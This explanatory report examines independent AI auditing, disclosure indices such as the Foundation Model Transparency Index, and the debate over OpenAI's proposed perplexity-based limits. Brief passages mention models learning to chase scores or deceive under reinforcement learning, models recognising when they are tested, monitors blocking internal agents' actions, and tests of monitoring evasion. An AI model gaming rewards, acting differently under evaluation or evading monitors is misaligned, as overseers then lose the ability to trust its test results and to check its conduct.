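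*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing in either direction. Long waits would make the rule more effective but shrink an already small pool of experts. An evaluator that hired nobody from the industry might be more independent but less able to notice what a company had left out.

### A common fund

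Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own assessors. Each leading company would put about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. That would be about $10 million for a company that spent $19 billion, and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. The fund would set standards for assessors, then select and pay them. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

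The proposal draws on the history of financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. Under a common fund, an assessor that criticised one company would not lose that company's fees. The companies as a group could still reduce their contributions if they disliked the results, unless a law or contract stopped them. The fund also would not give assessors the right to enter a company or see its models.

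Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, to start a pooled fund. Over a year later, pooled funding was still only an idea. In August 2026 AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, raised the idea again, along with a simpler rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Research.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has issued a voluntary standard for evaluators called AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* advertised the network's launch with speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND, among others. SecureBio helped write the standard and has adopted it. METR's *Careers* says that METR also contributed.

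SecureBio describes how it meets the standard. It asks for a version of the model close to the planned release and another without safeguards. If its access was too limited to judge some risk, it must state this in its report. SecureBio chooses its own methods and discloses payments and other conflicts of interest. Companies see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

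SecureBio has added stricter rules of its own, several of which would have prevented the FrontierMath dispute. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself, doesn't give companies the solutions to its other private tasks, and forbids them to train on any part of its tests. It also gives companies only summary scores, so they can't work out which tasks to improve on.

Such rules can't help an evaluator that has no right to publish, such as SecureBio in Anthropic's lowest access tier. A company could leave every unfavourable finding in a report and still keep the report private.

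### AI Assurance Levels

Two assessments may count as "independent audits" even if one auditor read a company's documents and the other inspected its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
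| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer claims on trust and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

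By this scale, even the best audits in early 2026 could have missed a determined attempt to mislead the auditor. METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed used interviews and internal data, which gave it some features of AAL-2. The levels remain a proposal, and many of the people who wrote it work for organisations that could get more work from it, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. That is a reason to examine their argument carefully, though people who have audited AI companies are also the most likely to know what such audits miss.

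In August 2026, AVERI and Google tested a technique that could make deeper access safer. It let AVERI evaluate a small Gemini model without receiving the model or showing Google the questions. When an evaluator tests a model through the company's servers, the company can read the questions, but few companies would hand over the model instead. AVERI and Google first approved the software that would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The encrypted model and questions then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

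The protection was incomplete because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and because Google's own services verified the enclave. According to MINT Research, the computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI published no safety score for the model. The technique would not have solved the main problem with FrontierMath, since OpenAI already owned the questions.

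### The international network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government testers from nine countries and the European Union, including the British and American institutes. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators on automated tests, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers. Under this guidance, evaluators should first define what they want to measure, then choose tests that measure it and are neither too easy nor too hard. They should also compare a sample of automated grades with human judgements and record every change they make to the method.

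The guidance leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. These are central to most assessments that require a company's cooperation. The guidance also has no section on funding or conflicts of interest, so an evaluator could follow all of it while letting a company pay its fees and choose what it publishes.

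Some members have gone further on their own. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators should at least report their methods, the limits of their results and any potential conflicts of interest. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), the AI Office asked experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators should have to be under the EU's code of practice. The requirements it sets will affect how many organisations can do the work, because disclosing a conflict is much easier than removing it.

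### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to a company's own safety work. In an August 2025 report, it describes three uses: checking the company's tests and reasoning, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. It considers outside assessment most useful when a model is near or above a dangerous capability threshold, or when the company is trying a new kind of safeguard. It also says that assessors should receive only the information they need.

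There are practical reasons for this caution. Few organisations can do the work securely, the methods vary in quality, and a company's own staff know its systems better than any outside assessor. An assessor who leaked a model or a method for making weapons could do great harm. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this, but they want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and to adjust the scope of an audit as problems emerge.

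The two sides disagree most about who decides when an audit is needed. Under the forum's approach, the company decides, relying largely on its own tests to judge whether a model is close enough to a threshold to justify a thorough outside assessment. A company that underestimates its model is therefore less likely to call in outside assessors who could correct the mistake.

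## Scoring companies on what they disclose

Several organisations grade AI companies on how much they tell the public about their models. The most detailed grades come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since October 2023. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose AI model.) The index scores each company and its most important model on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each yes. The latest edition came out in December 2025, and Stanford CRFM lists none for 2026.

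### What earns a point

Each question in the index, called an indicator, has a short definition, notes on what counts as a good enough answer, and an example. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

One indicator asks whether the company discloses the compute used in the final training run. To earn the point, the company must give a figure to at least one significant digit, cover all stages of training and explain how it measured or estimated the total. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM earned the point with an estimate of 5.66×10^23 FLOP for its Granite 3.0 8B model, based on 832,102 chip-hours at a measured 6.8×10^17 operations per chip-hour. Readers can check this estimate because IBM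 also disclosed that it trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, the usual shortcut for estimating training compute, gives 5.76×10^23 FLOP, which is within 2% of IBM's figure.

Google got no point for its answer about Gemini 2.5 Pro's compute. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring compute but won't publish the result. Google argued that the number, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers. The scorers noted this explanation, but explaining why a number is withheld doesn't earn a point on this indicator.

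xAI had more to lose than IBM by revealing how it trains its models, because it is at the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is almost 900 times IBM's figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) observes that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

A company can also earn points without releasing any data. IBM got three points on questions about newly commissioned human-written training data by stating that it had acquired none. It got another for describing how it pays for licensed data, although a contract prevented it from giving its terms with one supplier. These rules are sensible, since a company shouldn't lose points over something it doesn't do or can't legally reveal. But they mean that a company can score 95 without publishing 95 pieces of information.

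### Evidence and appeals

The index uses only information from the companies themselves, such as model cards, technical papers and regulatory filings. News reports don't count. A company can also submit its own report answering all 100 questions, which the researchers publish. Seven companies did so in 2025. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched the companies' documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed information they had found on eight.

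Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the other 138 cases by discussion and sent every company its provisional scores. The companies then clarified or corrected an average of about 19 answers each, which raised the final average score from about 31 to 41.

A company's score therefore depends heavily on how much work it puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Some of this gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to write reports. To gauge how much, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators on which companies can score only by releasing something publicly, such as the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, which suggests that writing a report adds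 a lot to a company's score.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and the Israeli company AI21 Labs scored 66. The other ten companies scored between 14 and 46, with xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney at the bottom. Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the make-up of their training data and 26% for compute. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used.

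Stanford CRFM has partnerships with IBM and Google. It says these did not affect the scores, and readers can check the published answers and scoring notes for signs of favouritism.

### Why the average fell

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported an average of 58, so the average fell by 17 points in a year. Most of this fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Nine companies appear in both editions:

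| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49. The four companies new to the index in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22, which pulled the overall average down by more than 8 points. The remaining 2 to 3 points came from the loss of five companies that had scored well in 2024.

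Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. Many of the revised ones are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several things its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

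Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the companies in the table fell by an average of only about 2 points. But that average includes large gains by IBM and Writer, and the other five companies that wrote reports in both years all lost points.

The best evidence that some companies became more secretive comes from their answers to particular questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its training data. Mistral's main model used to be open-weight, but its 2025 model was closed. Other lost points are less clear evidence of secrecy. Meta, for example, lost a point because it gave the number of chip-hours for Llama 4 but not the number of chips, although chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute. Transparency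 across the industry did decline somewhat, but by far less than 17 points.

### Whether scores change behaviour

The best evidence that the index changes what companies disclose comes from its 2024 edition, which used the same 100 indicators as the first but asked companies to write reports. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company scored in both years disclosed something new. Some published their training compute for the first time. Because this information appeared in reports written for the index, the companies probably wouldn't have published all of it otherwise. Some of the new information was minor, such as statements that a company had used no human labour to create its training data.

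The effect also seems to have been short-lived. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% (14 of the 19 contacted) to 30% (7 of 23). One company said it was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Even a company that keeps taking part may stop answering a question. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute to the index in 2024 but withheld it a year later.

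The index also showed some signs of influencing companies in 2025. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made safety promises to the Biden White House had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. The two groups contain different companies, so the figures can't show how large the effect was.

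IBM's improvement could also be due to the index, since nearly all of its answers copy the format of the researchers' examples. But IBM advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, and business customers have their own reasons to ask about training data and risks. Without a comparable group of companies that nobody scored, researchers cannot separate the two causes.

The largest AI companies have responded less. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the lowest scores but gain little from a very high one. The index has therefore done more to get willing companies to write down what they know than to get frontier companies to reveal information competitors could use.

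### Grading conduct as well as disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how responsibly they behave, including what they disclose. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

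The Stanford index scored eight of these nine companies in 2025. (The ninth, Z.ai, got a D- overall from the institute.)

| Company | Stanford index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026: overall | AI Safety Index, 2026: information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D- |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | D |
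| Mistral | 18 | F | D- |
| xAI | 14 | F | D |

Both indices have the same top three, with Anthropic first. They disagree most about DeepSeek, which did fairly well on the Stanford index because it disclosed technical details such as its chips and how long training took. The other index's experts gave it an F for risk assessment and an F for having no published safety framework. The two rankings could suit different readers, such as a researcher who wants to reproduce DeepSeek's model and a regulator worried about its risks.

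Expert graders can notice when a company's documents look better than its conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to stop development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and the experts criticised them for it. An index that only checks whether a policy is public would score a weakened policy the same as the original.

This method is harder for outsiders to check. The Stanford researchers publish a reason for each point, but the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The panel also includes people with strong public positions on AI policy, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A different panel might well have graded differently, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

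Small changes in a letter grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when a C+ starts at 2.3. If one of the seven experts had graded it one step higher overall, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and OpenAI would have kept its C+. xAI failed with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is much more informative.

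### Safety frameworks and missing system cards

A comparison of safety frameworks can describe them, grade them or record whether they exist. METR's comparison of 12 frameworks only describes them, which is useful to a company writing its own framework or a lawmaker deciding what to require, but leaves readers to judge which frameworks are adequate. The Stanford index gives a point to any company that discloses the level at which it would consider a risk unacceptable, and seven of the 13 companies earned it in 2025.

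xAI's framework shows why the choice of method matters. The Future of Life Institute gave it a D, partly because nothing in it links a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. A threshold with no consequences may satisfy a checklist, but it doesn't limit what the company can do.

The simplest check on system cards is whether the developer published one when it released the model. Two models failed this check in spring 2025. Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A deadline would have dealt with Google's delay, but OpenAI's decision raises the question of who determines which models need a card.

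The Stanford index captured only one of these cases. On one indicator, a company earns a point if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned this point, so Google missed it for Gemini 2.5. The index scores one main model per company, and OpenAI's was o3, so the missing card for GPT-4.1 did not affect its score. A tracker that checks every release would catch such gaps, but it would count a two-page card and a 200-page card equally unless someone also read them.

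### How much detail is enough

A published test result is of limited use if readers can't tell how the company got it. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Stanford index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others need to repeat them. None disclosed how much of the test material also appeared in the model's training data. Only five named the outside organisations that had assessed their models' risks.

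STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to solve this problem for tests of chemical and biological risks. Under STREAM, a company should explain which dangerous ability a test measures and what score would be worrying. It should also describe how it wrote and graded the questions, which version of the model it tested, what tools the model had, and how well people did on the same test. Finally, it should explain how the results led to its conclusion about risk.

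Suppose a system card reports that a model correctly answered 60% of a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. That result is alarming if specialists average 30% on the same questions, but much less so if they average 90%. The score could also be misleading if the company tested a version that refuses dangerous questions, because it would then partly measure refusals. A card that follows STREAM would include the specialists' average and disclose whether the tested version refuses such questions.

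Wan and colleagues drew on STREAM when they wrote the index's indicators, and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the standard and the indicators. STREAM asks for more than the index does, because a company can earn the index's point for publishing risk tests without reporting how people performed on the same tests. But STREAM covers only how a company reports its tests, so a company could follow it fully while running too few tests or choosing easy ones.

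METR's list of what companies should share includes subjects that may never appear in a system card: hidden misalignment, harm by AI agents inside the company, and the speed of AI-assisted research. None of the Stanford index's 100 indicators specifically addresses any of these. A company could therefore earn a perfect score, including points for disclosing its water use and team structure, without informing the public about the risks that METR considers most important.

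METR's questions would be difficult to turn into yes-or-no indicators. A checklist would have recorded that Anthropic published an argument about automated research, but METR had to read the argument closely to find that the staff survey behind it was too small and too coarse to support the conclusion.

### Paperwork and safety

A common objection to disclosure scores is that they reward paperwork over safety, and the Stanford results give it some support. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on effort. A large company can assign staff to write usage policies and fill in forms without making its models any safer. IBM's score of 95 is little evidence of whether its models are less dangerous than Anthropic's, and any difference is more likely to come from the models' capabilities than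 from IBM's answers.

Wan and colleagues value transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding companies accountable and reducing harm, and don't present the index as a measure of safety. They made the indicators stricter partly because they accept that earlier editions gave points for useless answers. This is a good defence of individual indicators, but the total still isn't a meaningful measure of safety, because the index gives a published change log the same weight as a published risk evaluation.

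Grading companies' conduct reduces the problem but does not remove it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that even the Future of Life Institute's grades do not certify that particular models perform safely. Separate grades for each area at least show where a company is more open than safe. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe, which was the highest grade any company got in that area.

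The more persuasive defence of disclosure is that outsiders can't challenge an argument a company never publishes. METR could publicly criticise Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had relied on it in a published report. The answers behind a disclosure score are therefore more useful than the score itself for judging a company's safety.

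## Influence on voluntary disclosure

Companies voluntarily publish a good deal of information about their models, and some outside trackers claim part of the credit. These claims are hard to test because they depend on what the company would have done otherwise, and companies seldom explain their reasons. The best evidence is usually an acknowledgement in the company's document, a close match with the tracker's methods or wording, or a change that addresses a specific criticism.

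### Influence or coincidence

A company may adopt a measure that an outsider invented. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's 16-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview and names METR as the source. But a company that quotes a flattering score has not necessarily become more open. Anthropic also misreads the result as the length of time the model could work. Adoption is better evidence of influence if the company applies the method to its own data and keeps using it when the results are unfavourable.

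Companies can also develop similar measures on their own. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three that Anthropic designed itself. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work from August. Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 decisions made by Anthropic's internal agents. In one week of July, 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety. METR also asks about automated research and the supervision of internal agents, but people worried about the same risks could easily arrive at the same questions independently.

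Evaluators can also influence disclosure by publicly contradicting a company. If an evaluator finds a fault in a company's argument and the company then fixes it, the evaluator probably had some effect. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 between METR's two reviews, which fits this pattern. A routine update that left the criticised passage unchanged would not be evidence of influence.

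Independent organisations can also give companies a ready-made format for disclosure. When Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, it credited METR (then ARC Evals) with originating the approach. This credit is much stronger evidence of METR's influence than the similarities among the twelve frameworks METR later compared, because many of those companies had also signed a pledge in Seoul that asked for the same elements.

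Pressure from the press, employees or investors is the hardest to trace. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a "safety evaluations hub", a web page of test results that it promised to update between releases. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presents the hub as a response to criticism, after weeks of complaints about missing and late safety reports, and a newspaper report that OpenAI employees thought testing was rushed. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’* notes that the hub appeared on the same day as a critical CNBC article, and that CNBC had contacted OpenAI well before publication.

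The timing suggests that the CNBC article may have prompted OpenAI's hub. However, Meta, which the article also covered, announced research that same day, including a dataset on molecules, and the article is unlikely to have prompted that. A leaked discussion of the hub would be better evidence of what prompted it, as would a demand from employees or shareholders that the hub met point by point. The hub's results also came from tests already included in OpenAI's system cards, so the main gain was the promise of updates.

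### Epoch AI's index in a system card

The clearest case of adoption is Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to double the pace of its progress. The model passed nearly all the thresholds on Anthropic's older tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer help. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

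Anthropic built its in-house index, AECI, from Epoch AI's code for the capability index, crediting Ho and colleagues' paper and adding its own benchmarks. METR later used AECI in its acceleration study. Anthropic drew one straight line through the scores of its best models up to a chosen release and another from that release onwards, then divided the second slope by the first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, gives the slopes for the three releases Anthropic tried.

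| Release where the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The largest ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between the scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had a wide error bar, and a modest error in it could change the ratio a great deal. The other two ratios, both close to two, are less sensitive to such errors.

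This was an awkward result to publish, and Anthropic had to explain why it did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress. It argued that human researchers had made the advances behind the jump, and that any help from AI would have come from earlier, weaker models. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic also investigated several early reports of major discoveries by the model, and the discoveries turned out to be smaller than reported.

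Anthropic acknowledged that its most direct evidence, interviews with the researchers, was also the hardest to substantiate in public. Epoch AI's method therefore helped make the bend in the trend public, although much of the explanation for it stayed private. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't check Anthropic's own numbers.

Anthropic used the index again for Claude Opus 4.7. The LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes the model's system card, which placed the model about one point above a trend of 13.6 points a year. This repeated use is good evidence that the method has become part of how Anthropic reports on its models. It doesn't show that Epoch AI caused Anthropic to disclose its pace of progress, since Anthropic might have built another measure for the same purpose.

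### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a closely guarded trade secret at most frontier companies. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −log₂ *p* bits.

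Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The losses are 1, 2, 1 and 0 bits, an average of 1 bit per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, here 2¹ = 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had two equally likely tokens to choose from. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss. It measured each model on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

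Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they reach a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

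### Seven times faster

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI had published the data, but METR's calculation made it much easier to see how sharply the trend had changed.

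The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Progress during that earlier period was also uneven. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. It then barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz observes, apart from a drop with the larger GPT-4.5.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a simple explanation for the jump: after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. On this account, the recent pace is partly a one-off recovery. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation,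 although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The data also have technical weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss cannot reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove nearly half of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.3, the same drop would remove only a quarter.

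Capability indices did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a hard problem, so better prediction need not improve problem-solving equally. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

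### Why the companies' numbers don't compare

Companies use different programs, called tokenisers, to divide text into tokens, and this alone can change a model's loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 250 bits. If one company's tokeniser splits the file into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200 longer ones, the first model's loss is 1 bit per token and the second's is 1.25, which makes the second model look worse.

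The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser splits code into fewer tokens, the graph would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes solves the tokeniser problem, since both models in the example score 0.25 bits per byte. Scores still depend on the test text, because computer code is often more predictable than a novel and a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Companies would need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and would have to keep it out of future training data.

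Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had access to the same test set. With OpenAI's permission, it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, called this access a special case and suggested that companies might need to switch to bits per byte.

### Anthropic's reply

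Several people then pressed Anthropic to publish its own figures. Cotra hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish or explain its objections. Nathan Calvin, who suspected that METR's redacted report contained Anthropic's figures, argued that OpenAI's release had shown they could not be very commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and the restrictions on what it could publish were due to last until 14 December.

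Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December anyway. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that he was "responding in kind" to Pachocki. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but by a competitor rather than an independent organisation. METR's analysis and the public calls may have helped, but we cannot separate their effect from OpenAI's using the available record.

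Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report the figures he used to make this point. The capability scores come from AECI.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
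|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A company could make its model appear worse at prediction than it was, for example by leaving out training data that resembled the test text, while improving the model in other ways. It might also build a smaller base model and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or deceive. Anthropic's larger models had lower, and therefore better, automated misalignment scores, ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence against using smaller base models,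 because the models differ in more than size and, as Kaplan acknowledges, may increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also warns that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models, then move ahead quickly once the limit is lifted.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because OpenAI had already admitted that perplexity misses reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, and had proposed using other measurements as well. Kaplan wants an index like Epoch AI's, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with embedded auditors to check the results. Outside trackers already measure two of these, so their methods would matter more under his plan than under a limit based mainly on loss.

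Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to Faisal, outsiders had assumed far more. Trackers had no reliable way to find this out, and they now have an upper bound to check their estimates against. But the statement covers only most models, and Anthropic did not give a figure for each, so trackers can't use it to confirm the estimate for any particular model.

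### What companies have pledged

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests and limitations. They also agreed to have outside experts try to make the models misbehave, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They could keep details of dangerous capabilities private if publishing them would be irresponsible. More companies joined later, but xAI did not. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best ones at that time, which left companies room to argue about which new models counted.

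Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* around the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to explain how it was putting the framework into practice. Companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would expose commercial secrets and do more harm than good, but they were supposed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

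The White House Accord followed on 29 September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, summarised it as an agreement by the companies to set standards and best practices that make their systems safer, and argued that discussing perplexity could further its goals. His summary includes no specific figure that a company must publish, so OpenAI's disclosure looks more like an attempt to give the agreement some content than a requirement of it.

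Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Through the Paris Call, an evaluator might therefore learn of an incident at OpenAI but not of a similar one at Google.

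None of these pledges carries penalties. A company that breaks one may suffer bad publicity, but only if somebody notices. Trackers have done much of the checking and found, for example, that most of the companies in the 2023 pledge had published nothing on how they protect their models from theft.

### The argument over self-regulation

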